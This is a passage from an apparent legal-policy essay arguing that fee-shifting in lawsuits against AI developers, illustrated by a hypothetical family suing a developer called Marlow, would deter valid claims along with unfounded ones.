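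AI developers would probably have the same experience. If the family of Reed's victim sued Marlow and lost, it could not pay Marlow's $5 million legal bill. The threat of owing that much might still stop the family from suing, even if it had good reason to think Marlow knew of the danger, because it could not see the testers' report before it sued. Fee-shifting would therefore deter valid claims as well as unfounded ones. A legislature could limit fee-shifting to suits that a judge found to have no reasonable basis, but few grieving families bring such suits, and most of the claims Marlow would win at trial would not qualify.
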